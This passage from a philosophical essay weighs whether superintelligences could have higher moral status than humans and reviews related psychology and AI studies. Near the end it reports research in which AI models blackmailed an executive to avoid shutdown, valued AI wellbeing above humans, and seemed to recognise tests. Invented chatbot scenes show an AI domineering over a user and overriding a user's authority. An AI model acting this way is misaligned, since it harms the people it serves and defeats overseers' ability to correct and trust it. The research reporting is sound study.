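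The threshold view gives every person equal status but doesn't determine how many persons there are. If the open ruler speaks to each of the city's residents through a separate copy, and each copy is a person, the copies' interests together count for as much as those of the whole human population, even though no copy ranks above any resident. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, and they think people would accept such a rule for humans who could duplicate themselves. The rule would prevent anyone from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it wouldn't determine how much the copies' interests count in other decisions, such as whom to save in a fire.

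One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay rejected the whole exercise on religious grounds. In the tradition that God made humans in his image, dignity doesn't depend on abilities, so nobody can have more of it by being more able. That would rule out higher standing based on quantity or new properties. It would also leave open whether a machine had any dignity, because God might have given it only to humans.

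### Gaining more and mattering more

A being can have a strong claim to resources without having a high moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a *super-patient* if it has superhuman moral status. A super-beneficiary has more at stake than a human, whereas a super-patient's interests would weigh more than a human's even if both had the same amount at stake.

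Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom think super-beneficiaries are likely to be possible, for several independent reasons. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people, need fewer resources, enjoy pleasures without getting bored, or have preferences that are easy to satisfy. As an illustration, they suggest that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one.

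*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it responds to conflates two ways of outweighing people. That paper defines a super-beneficiary as a single being, but the first reason it gives is that digital minds could soon outnumber humans. The difference matters for rank, because a small town may lose a vote to a large city without anyone in the town ranking below anyone in the city. Similarly, if billions of AI systems together outweighed humans, no human would have to be anyone's inferior, but a single being that outweighed all humans would be harder to regard as an equal.

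Suppose one resident and one superintelligence have to share 100 units of some resource. Each unit gives the resident 1 unit of well-being and the superintelligence 1,000, no matter how many units either already has. The table compares five rules for dividing the resource.

| Rule | Resource: resident | Resource: superintelligence | Well-being: resident | Well-being: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
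| Equal shares of the resource | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50,000 |
| Equal well-being | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Greatest total, with equal weights | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Greatest total, with the superintelligence's well-being counting tenfold | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Greatest total, with 20 units guaranteed to the resident | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80,000 |

Only the tenfold rule gives the superintelligence's interests extra weight because of its status. The extra weight doesn't change the result here, because the superintelligence already gets everything under equal weights. Under the greatest-total rule, the resident would get something only if her well-being counted at least 1,000 times as much as the superintelligence's. If the superintelligence, like the resident, gained just 1 unit of well-being from each unit of resource, every division between them would be equally good under the greatest-total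 rule with equal weights. A tenfold weight would then give the superintelligence all 100 units purely because of its status.

The results remain extreme even if each extra unit does less good than the last. Suppose that each doubling of a share brings its owner the same gain, and that this gain is 1,000 times greater for the superintelligence. The rule of maximizing the total would then give the resident about 0.1 of a unit with equal weights, and about 0.01 if the superintelligence's well-being counted tenfold. Status now makes a difference, but she loses nearly everything even with equal weights.

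A resident with nothing might reply, and many philosophers would agree, that a rule can count every unit of well-being equally and still fail to count *her* equally. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that on many views people don't have to give all their possessions to whoever would gain most, and that taking those possessions would be wrong. But they show that more familiar principles also create problems. If the city paid every person the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. If the city instead tried to give everyone equal benefits, the money that buys a human one more day of life could buy a digital mind a year.

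In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. The human share is tiny, but AI might make the total enormously larger. If the total grew from 100 units to a million, 0.01 per cent would be 100 units, as much as there was to share at the start. The super-beneficiaries would give up almost nothing.

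A guaranteed minimum of this kind is compatible with almost any view of what humans are worth. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to protecting groups that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. People protect the elderly as their equals, but most would say that a rhino matters less than a person, and the royal family traditionally ranks above everyone else. Residents living comfortably on a guaranteed share couldn't tell from its size whether the superintelligence thought of them as fellow citizens or the way people think of rhinos. They would need to know how it made decisions about them, including whether it asked for their views before setting the share.

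### Whether moral unequals can relate as equals

Relational egalitarians usually argue that people should relate as equals *because* they are moral equals. If a superintelligence had higher moral status, this argument would not apply to its relations with humans, and it isn't obvious what should replace it.

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Relational egalitarianism and moral unequals*, consider some egalitarians' view that equal relationships make the world better whether or not they benefit anyone. If this is true of relationships between moral equals, it is natural to think it is also true of relationships between moral unequals, though perhaps to a lesser degree. A superintelligence of higher moral status would then have a reason to relate to residents as equals, even if they would be just as happy being treated as its inferiors.

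Justice may instead require moral unequals to relate *as* unequals. *Animals and Relational Egalitarianism(s)* (Bengtson, 2022) distinguishes four versions of relational egalitarianism with different implications for animals, and argues that if humans and animals are not moral equals, it would be unjust for them to relate as equals. Few people would object to this in the case of a dog, since it would be odd to give a dog half the say in where the household lives.

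When humans are the lesser party, the same principle implies that a superintelligence would act unjustly by sharing power equally with them. If it let the mayor veto its plans, or gave residents' views the same weight as its own, it would be treating moral inferiors as social equals. This would be unjust even if everyone preferred the arrangement and benefited from it, because the principle depends on status, not interests. This conclusion is very hard to believe. A better explanation of why dogs don't vote on moving house is that they can't understand the question. A superintelligence could explain most questions to a resident well enough for her to have a view.

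Bengtson also argues that some relations are "non-unequal", meaning neither equal nor unequal. A superintelligence that lived among people without ruling them or competing with them might have this kind of relation with them. The open ruler couldn't have it with the city, because its orders already make their power unequal.

Magaña and Cass, in *Relational equality and the status of animals*, try to extend the relational ideal to animals without assuming that animals are our moral equals. They note that people have given animals very different ranks, from gods to enemies in war, as in Australia's campaign against emus. They discuss three reasons for thinking that equality of rank can't matter to animals: animals can't treat us as equals in return, they may have no sense of self-worth for low rank to damage, and many philosophers deny that they are our moral equals. Magaña and Cass argue that,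 whatever the facts about animal minds, all three reasons rest on a mistaken idea of what relational justice demands. Magaña (2025) concludes that some hierarchies between humans and animals may be unjust.

People under a superintelligence would have a stronger case against social hierarchy than animals do. They can keep promises to it, argue with it and treat it as an equal, and they would understand if it treated them as inferiors. The only remaining objection would be that they are not its moral equals, and Magaña and Cass deny that this is decisive. If they are right, a superintelligence could have higher moral standing than people and still wrong them by setting up a social hierarchy with itself at the top.

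In later work on social egalitarianism, van Wietmarschen also argues against defining "relating as equals" as conforming to some conception of moral equality. If he is right, we can ask whether the open ruler treats residents as equals without first settling what each of them is worth. That would be a great advantage, because it is much easier to find out whether the ruler consults residents and answers their complaints than whether a higher moral status exists.

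These arguments also make it harder to justify how humans treat animals. Humans kill billions of animals a year for what McMahan considers a trivial difference in the pleasure of eating. Someone would find it awkward to defend this while hoping that a far more able being will count human interests fully even though it doesn't need to.

### Equal weight by choice

A superintelligence that believed it had a higher status could still choose to give residents' interests the same weight as its own. A man with a right to the last place in a lifeboat can give it to a stranger, and she loses nothing if he believes he had the better claim. Bengtson and Munch think that relating as equals doesn't require regarding each other as equals, so they could accept that such a superintelligence relates to people as equals.

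But the man can give up only his own place. If the city contained several superintelligences of higher status, and the open ruler counted a patient's pain the same as theirs, it would be giving up their claims. On Kagan's view, they could fairly complain, and the ruler would have to choose between treating humans as equals and treating its own kind justly. On Buchanan's view, it would not face this choice, because humans and superintelligences that were persons would all have the same status.

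If the superintelligence gave residents equal weight but could stop doing so at any time, they would also depend on its goodwill, as slaves depend on a kind master's. A resident whose neighbours ignored her could turn to other people or the courts, but she would have no such remedy if an unchecked superintelligence began to ignore her.

Whether she had been its moral equal would still matter. If she was, the superintelligence would wrong her by giving her less weight, and she could tell it so, even if it didn't listen. If it had a higher status, the equal weight might have been a favour, and the giver of a favour can usually stop without wronging anyone. She would also have had reason to be grateful for it, which on Kolodny's account is one way of submitting to a superior, and she could resent that even while she had full standing in practice.

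Agar would avoid the problem by not creating beings of higher status. He argues that nobody has a duty to create them and that, once they existed, their needs would take precedence over ours. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose a broader rule against creating AI systems when it is unclear whether they would deserve the same consideration as humans. A superintelligence that clearly had no interests of its own would satisfy both proposals. In the storm it could send all the electricity to the ward without giving anything up, so nobody would have to thank it for a sacrifice. But Schwitzgebel doubts that theorists will soon agree on which machines are conscious, so builders who followed the rule might have to stop well short of superintelligence.

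Shulman and Bostrom consider designing digital minds so that a large majority want to protect humans and would design their successors to want the same. Human standing would then depend on a settled disposition instead of a decision that the minds might revise at any moment. But Shulman and Bostrom worry that it may be wrong for people to engineer minds to consent to an arrangement that favours people. Parents teach their children to respect them, but many of us would object if parents fixed that respect in their children's genes. The objection would be at least as strong if the minds had a higher status than the people who designed them.

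A superintelligence might also be unsure whether moral status has degrees. Shulman and Bostrom defend their compromise partly as a hedge against moral error, and the same reasoning could lead a superintelligence to give humans' interests equal weight in case it owed them that. Residents would then have less reason to feel that they were living on its generosity, because it would be trying to meet a possible obligation. But its reason for giving them equal weight would weaken if it became more confident that it mattered more than they did, and they might be unable to understand why it had changed its mind.

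## Evidence on whether the hierarchies occur together

Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so nobody can observe whether its orders would lower the esteem or moral standing of the people who follow them. But psychologists have put students in charge of one another for an hour and recorded how they behaved. Other researchers have asked people about AI systems that tell them what to do, or tested how AI models judge people. If command nearly always came with contempt or disregard, these studies should show some sign of it.

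### Power without respect

Psychologists usually distinguish power, which is control over things other people value, from status, which is the respect other people have for a person. Status in this sense is close to esteem. Magee and Galinsky, in *Social Hierarchy*, argue that each tends to reinforce itself. Powerful people think and act in ways that help them keep and gain power, and respected people get more opportunities because others expect them to do well. Similarly, residents who remembered a superintelligence's last forecast would consult it first the next time, and the mayor would have fewer chances to show her own good judgment.

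Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The destructive nature of power without status*, varied power and status separately. They told 213 undergraduates that each would work with an unseen fellow student in a consulting firm. Some were told they would be the "Idea Producer", a role that students admired, and others that they would be the "Worker", who checked for typos and whom students looked down on. Everybody then chose tasks that their partner had to perform to enter a draw for $50. Half of the ten available tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. Partners could strike participants with low power from the draw, but not those with high power.

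Participants with high power and low status chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, compared with 0.67 for those with high power and high status. Among participants whose partner could retaliate, status made no significant difference. Fast and colleagues suggest that people who lack respect want to demean others, and that power frees them to do it. The difference between the two high-power groups is less than half a task, with a p-value of 0.03, so this is modest evidence by itself. *When the Bases of Social Hierarchy Collide*, a 2016 paper by Eric Anicich and colleagues, reports five more studies in which power without status led to conflict and demeaning treatment at work.

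According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen found that participants with a heightened sense of their own power treated others less fairly, while those with a heightened sense of their status treated others more fairly because they wanted to keep that status. People lose status when others stop respecting them, but they can keep power over people who hate them. The open ruler's position wouldn't depend on the residents' good opinion, so its fairness would have to come from its own values.

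These experiments show that power doesn't have one fixed effect on how its holders treat others. But they all varied how much people respected the person in command, whereas the question about a superintelligence is whether people under command lose respect. They also don't show what the holders thought of the people under them, since somebody can humiliate a partner out of resentment while envying him.

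The two roles in the experiment by Fast and colleagues were relative, so an Idea Producer would presumably have taken the unseen partner to be a Worker. Powerful Idea Producers therefore had the most reason to look down on their partners, yet they treated them better than powerful Workers treated theirs. They also didn't choose significantly more demeaning tasks than participants whose partners could retaliate. So neither unchecked power nor a partner's low status seems to have been enough to produce humiliation, although groups of about fifty people are too small to rule out a modest effect.

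A benevolent superintelligence would be unlikely to resent anybody for not admiring it, but the people who carried out its orders might be more dangerous. Suppose the open ruler relies on human wardens to keep residents indoors. The wardens can turn back their neighbours at the door, but everyone knows that the machine does the thinking and the wardens only pass on its orders. They would have power without status, and might treat residents with a contempt that the ruler itself didn't feel.

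### What people think of their subordinates and of themselves

*Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998) combined earlier studies of how powerful people evaluate others. As evaluators' power increased, they judged others more harshly and themselves more favourably. Differences in method accounted for much of the variation between studies, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

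Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013), in *Less power = less human?*, randomly assigned pairs of undergraduates to unequal roles. In one experiment the pairs cooperated on a mock hiring task, and in the other they competed in a game. The students then rated each other on personality traits, including "uniquely human" ones, which distinguish people from other animals. ProSocial World's *More power leads to more dehumanization* reports that about 300 students took part, and that those in the powerful roles credited their partners with fewer uniquely human traits. Because the roles were random, the result can't be due to arrogant people seeking power.

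However, Gwinn warned in CU Boulder's *More power leads to more dehumanization, says CU-Boulder study* (2013) that the researchers didn't know whose perception had changed. The powerful students may have come to think less of their partners, or the less powerful ones may have come to think more of theirs. Residents under the open ruler would care which it was, because their ruler would look down on them only in the first case.

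Johnson (2023) found no such effect with a more direct measure, the Ascent of Human scale, on which people openly rate how evolved various groups are. In one study, participants reported how powerful they felt and then rated several social groups. Power made no difference to the ratings in this study or in a second one. This suggests that power doesn't make people think less of everyone, but it doesn't contradict Gwinn's result, since feeling powerful in general is different from having power over a particular partner.

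Both groups of researchers studied humans, who often think they deserve whatever position they hold. A superintelligence might not share this bias, but the humans commanding it probably would. Even among people, the effects of power depend on how they understand it. *Power, status, and hierarchy* (van Kleef and Cheng, 2020) introduces a collection of review articles, one of which presents evidence that people who see power as a responsibility read others more accurately. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably see its power as a responsibility.

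People under someone else's power may also think less of themselves. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Power on Humanity*, asked students in Beijing to write about a time when they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them. The students then rated themselves on statements such as "I felt like I was mechanical and cold, like a robot". On a seven-point scale of humanity, the 104 students in the analysis averaged 5.29 after remembering powerlessness and 5.74 after remembering power. The ratings differed mainly in warmth, emotion and openness, and hardly at all in refinement and rationality.

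Even the lower score is well above the middle of the scale, so these students didn't feel subhuman. People who remember being powerless may also remember being treated badly, and that treatment could explain the result. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues therefore made one member of each pair a leader and the other a subordinate. The leader would direct the building of a Lego figure, and the leader's secret evaluation of the subordinate would determine how the pair's payment was divided. Subordinates again rated themselves as less human than leaders rated themselves, and they also believed that others saw them as less human. They gave these ratings before the building began, when no leader had yet mistreated them.

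But the researchers had told each pair that a personality questionnaire would decide who led. The subordinates may have concluded that they had scored badly, and this might have hurt them more than the prospect of taking orders. An experimenter could separate these effects by letting some pairs see the leader chosen by a coin toss. The open ruler's residents would know that the machine ruled because it was more capable, so they would be more like the students who believed in the questionnaire. If that belief caused the hurt, a ruler could not prevent it just by being polite.

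Living under a permanent ruler might also be stressful. Another review that van Kleef and Cheng introduce found that stable differences in status produce cardiovascular and hormonal signs of threat in lower-ranking people. When the ranking was unstable, higher-ranking people showed the threat response instead. Residents could hardly expect to overtake a superintelligence, so their lower rank would be stable.

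### Fear and admiration

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, distinguish two ways of gaining influence. Dominance works through fear. Henry Ford II humiliated employees at will and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." Prestige comes from skill or knowledge that others respect, and business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask the investor Warren Buffett for his. (A gentle ruler could dominate people in Pettit's sense without being dominant in this one.)

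In one study, groups of strangers completed a task and then rated one another. Dominant and prestigious members both had more influence, as judged by their groups and by outside observers, and as measured by whose views actually affected the outcome. Group members liked the prestigious but not the dominant. In a second study, which used eye tracking, people watching clips of the groups looked more at both kinds of leader than at anyone else. Earlier work had found an average correlation of −0.03 between dominance and prestige, so how much someone was feared barely predicted how much others respected them.

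People can follow others they don't admire, as free Romans followed the emperor's slave officials. But such influence may not last. *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* (Cheng, 2020) describes a study of student project teams in which dominant members were influential at first but had lost their advantage by the fourth week. The influence of prestigious members grew throughout the four-month study. Cheng explains that people, like many other primates, form coalitions against bullies, but rarely against those they admire.

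This protection works only if the coalition is stronger than the bully, so residents couldn't count on it against the open ruler. They might also never want to form a coalition, because a ruler that kept ending epidemics would gain prestige as well as power. The separation that Cheng and colleagues found in small groups might then disappear, since the same being would be unmatched in both power and skill.

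Prestige also brings the overspill that worries Wolff. Cheng reports that people adopt the beliefs of prestigious individuals even on subjects outside their expertise, and are more tolerant when these individuals break norms, because they trust them morally. This would be risky if people could not check a superintelligence's benevolence, because those who admired it most might be the slowest to object if it began to favour its own interests.

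Societies can hold some people in higher esteem without giving their interests more weight. In many foraging societies, Cheng writes, successful hunters have no right to decide who gets the meat, and their families aren't entitled to larger shares. Elected leaders among the Tsimane of Bolivia are highly regarded but likewise don't claim a larger share of goods. These customs depend on neighbours who can insist on sharing, though. A superintelligence would have to accept such a rule voluntarily unless humans could enforce it.

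### Taking direction from an AI

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented exchanges with a chatbot. In one, a worker with a deadline asks for something fun to do. The chatbot blocks everything except work for 48 hours, for the worker's own good. When the worker protests that people need rest, it threatens further restrictions and says, "Conformity to my plan is the only way forward."

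Twenty-one participants judged this behaviour bad, and the other seven gave mixed or ambiguous answers. The most common complaint was domination, which came up 31 times. Another 19 remarks were about the AI taking control it shouldn't have, including the complaint that it thought itself better than the human. One participant compared the AI to a baby monitor "with a stick".

These participants took the AI's orders as a sign of low esteem, as Quong would expect. But Banks wrote such arrogant lines for the AI that participants might have reached the same conclusion if it had only given advice. Nobody tested a courteous version. Participants were also judging a scene they had no part in. Several thought it mattered whether the worker had asked for the restriction or a manager had approved it, which suggests they objected partly to an AI acting without authorisation.

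In another of Banks's scenes, someone who has had a rough day asks an AI for a confidence boost, and it suggests that perhaps they are just a flop. Of the 28 participants, 16 called this bad, five fewer than called the restriction bad. People may mind an AI's control more than its contempt, but the scenes differ in too many ways, and the sample is too small, to be sure. In a third scene, a military AI goes over its user's head because its "analysis is superior". Twenty participants called that bad, while most of the five with mixed views thought the AI was probably right to put safety first.

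Participants complained in almost every scene that the AI wasn't doing its job. They expected a helpful tool, so the AI that restricted the worker may have angered them partly because they saw it as a disobedient servant. People who had obeyed a superintelligence since childhood might not feel this anger, but its absence wouldn't show that they had kept their standing. They might have stopped expecting anyone to consult them.

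Research on personnel decisions measures respect more directly. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Sarah Bankins and colleagues asked people to consider decisions about employees made by either a human manager or an AI. People generally felt the human treated them more respectfully, but on some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human. A superintelligence that mostly gave people what they wanted might therefore seem respectful enough to them, but perhaps not to the pilot it forbade to climb, who would be getting an unfavourable decision from a machine.

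David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon offered an explanation for this kind of reaction in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020). In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654, participants thought a decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a human made the same one. They assumed the algorithm had ignored their circumstances and anything else that was hard to measure. This is a complaint about standing, because they thought what they would have said about themselves hadn't counted.

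A superintelligence could answer that complaint by listening to a resident for as long as she wanted to talk, but other complaints might then become more serious. Kai Chi Yam and colleagues found in *When Your Boss Is a Robot* (2022) that workers were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. People may take criticism from a crude program as a malfunction, but take it as something closer to an insult when it comes from something that seems to have a mind. The open ruler would understand its residents better than any human manager could, so an order from it might hurt more than the same order from scheduling software.

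### How AI models judge people

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kyung-Hoon Kim, 2025) uses a game to test whether AI models expect humans to reason less well than machines. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. One who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. If everyone continues this reasoning to the end, they all pick 0. A player's choice therefore shows how far they expect the others to reason.

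Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 4,200 rounds of a game, telling them that their opponents were humans, other AI models or models like themselves. Twenty-one of them played differently depending on the opponent, as if humans were the least rational and models like themselves the most. The older and smaller models played the same way against all three, so the pattern seems to become more common as models improve.

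But the models were right to expect humans to pick higher numbers. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran this game for its readers in 2005, the winning number was about 21.6, so anyone who picked 0 would have lost. A model that picks a higher number against people is predicting their behaviour, which it may have learned to do from descriptions of such contests. A superintelligence that wanted to win would make the same prediction. The result is evidence that the models have a low estimate of human reasoning, but it isn't evidence that they have a low estimate of human worth.

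Models also tend to prefer writing by other models. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a human and one by an AI, and asked which item they would choose. For product descriptions written by GPT-4, the models chose the AI's version about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. The models weren't told who had written each description and may be responding to style, so their choices don't show that they think less of people.

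An AI system could lower some people's standing even if no human or machine held those people in contempt. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated recruitment for 24 occupations with a model screening the applications. Applicants who had used the same model to write their CVs were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who had written their own. An employer who used such a system would give less weight to applications from people who wrote their own CVs. A superintelligence might recognise and correct this bias, but only if it looked for it.

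In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested how AI models weigh people's interests. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another, and calculated the values that best explained the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of certain humans. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model might give humans lower standing than AI.

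The ten-to-one ratio may exaggerate the model's preference. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so the ratio depends on how strongly the model responds to numbers. Suppose that making a group ten times larger raises the model's chance of choosing it only from 50 to 59 per cent. If the model also chooses the Japanese group 59 per cent of the time when the groups are the same size, its exchange rate is ten to one. A slight preference combined with near indifference to numbers would then look like valuing some people ten times as much as others.

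The answers may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. A model that must choose between two outcomes has no way to indicate that it values them equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that small changes in method can greatly alter the results of such tests. Later in 2025, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium applied Mazeika and colleagues' method to newer models. Most still valued lives unequally, for example by race, although Grok 4 Fast valued them almost equally. This follow-up mainly compared groups of people, so it provides little evidence on whether newer models still put AI systems above humans.

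Models may also act differently from how they answer. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, 2025) put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. Even so, most models sacrificed the executive's interests to keep themselves running, and doing so didn't require a low opinion of him.

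A superintelligence that behaved like this wouldn't be benevolent, so the experiment can't show how a benevolent one would treat people. It does show how hard a benevolent one may be to recognise. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, almost never resorted to blackmail but sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. If a model spares the executive, developers still have to find out whether it gave weight to his interests or only recognised the test.
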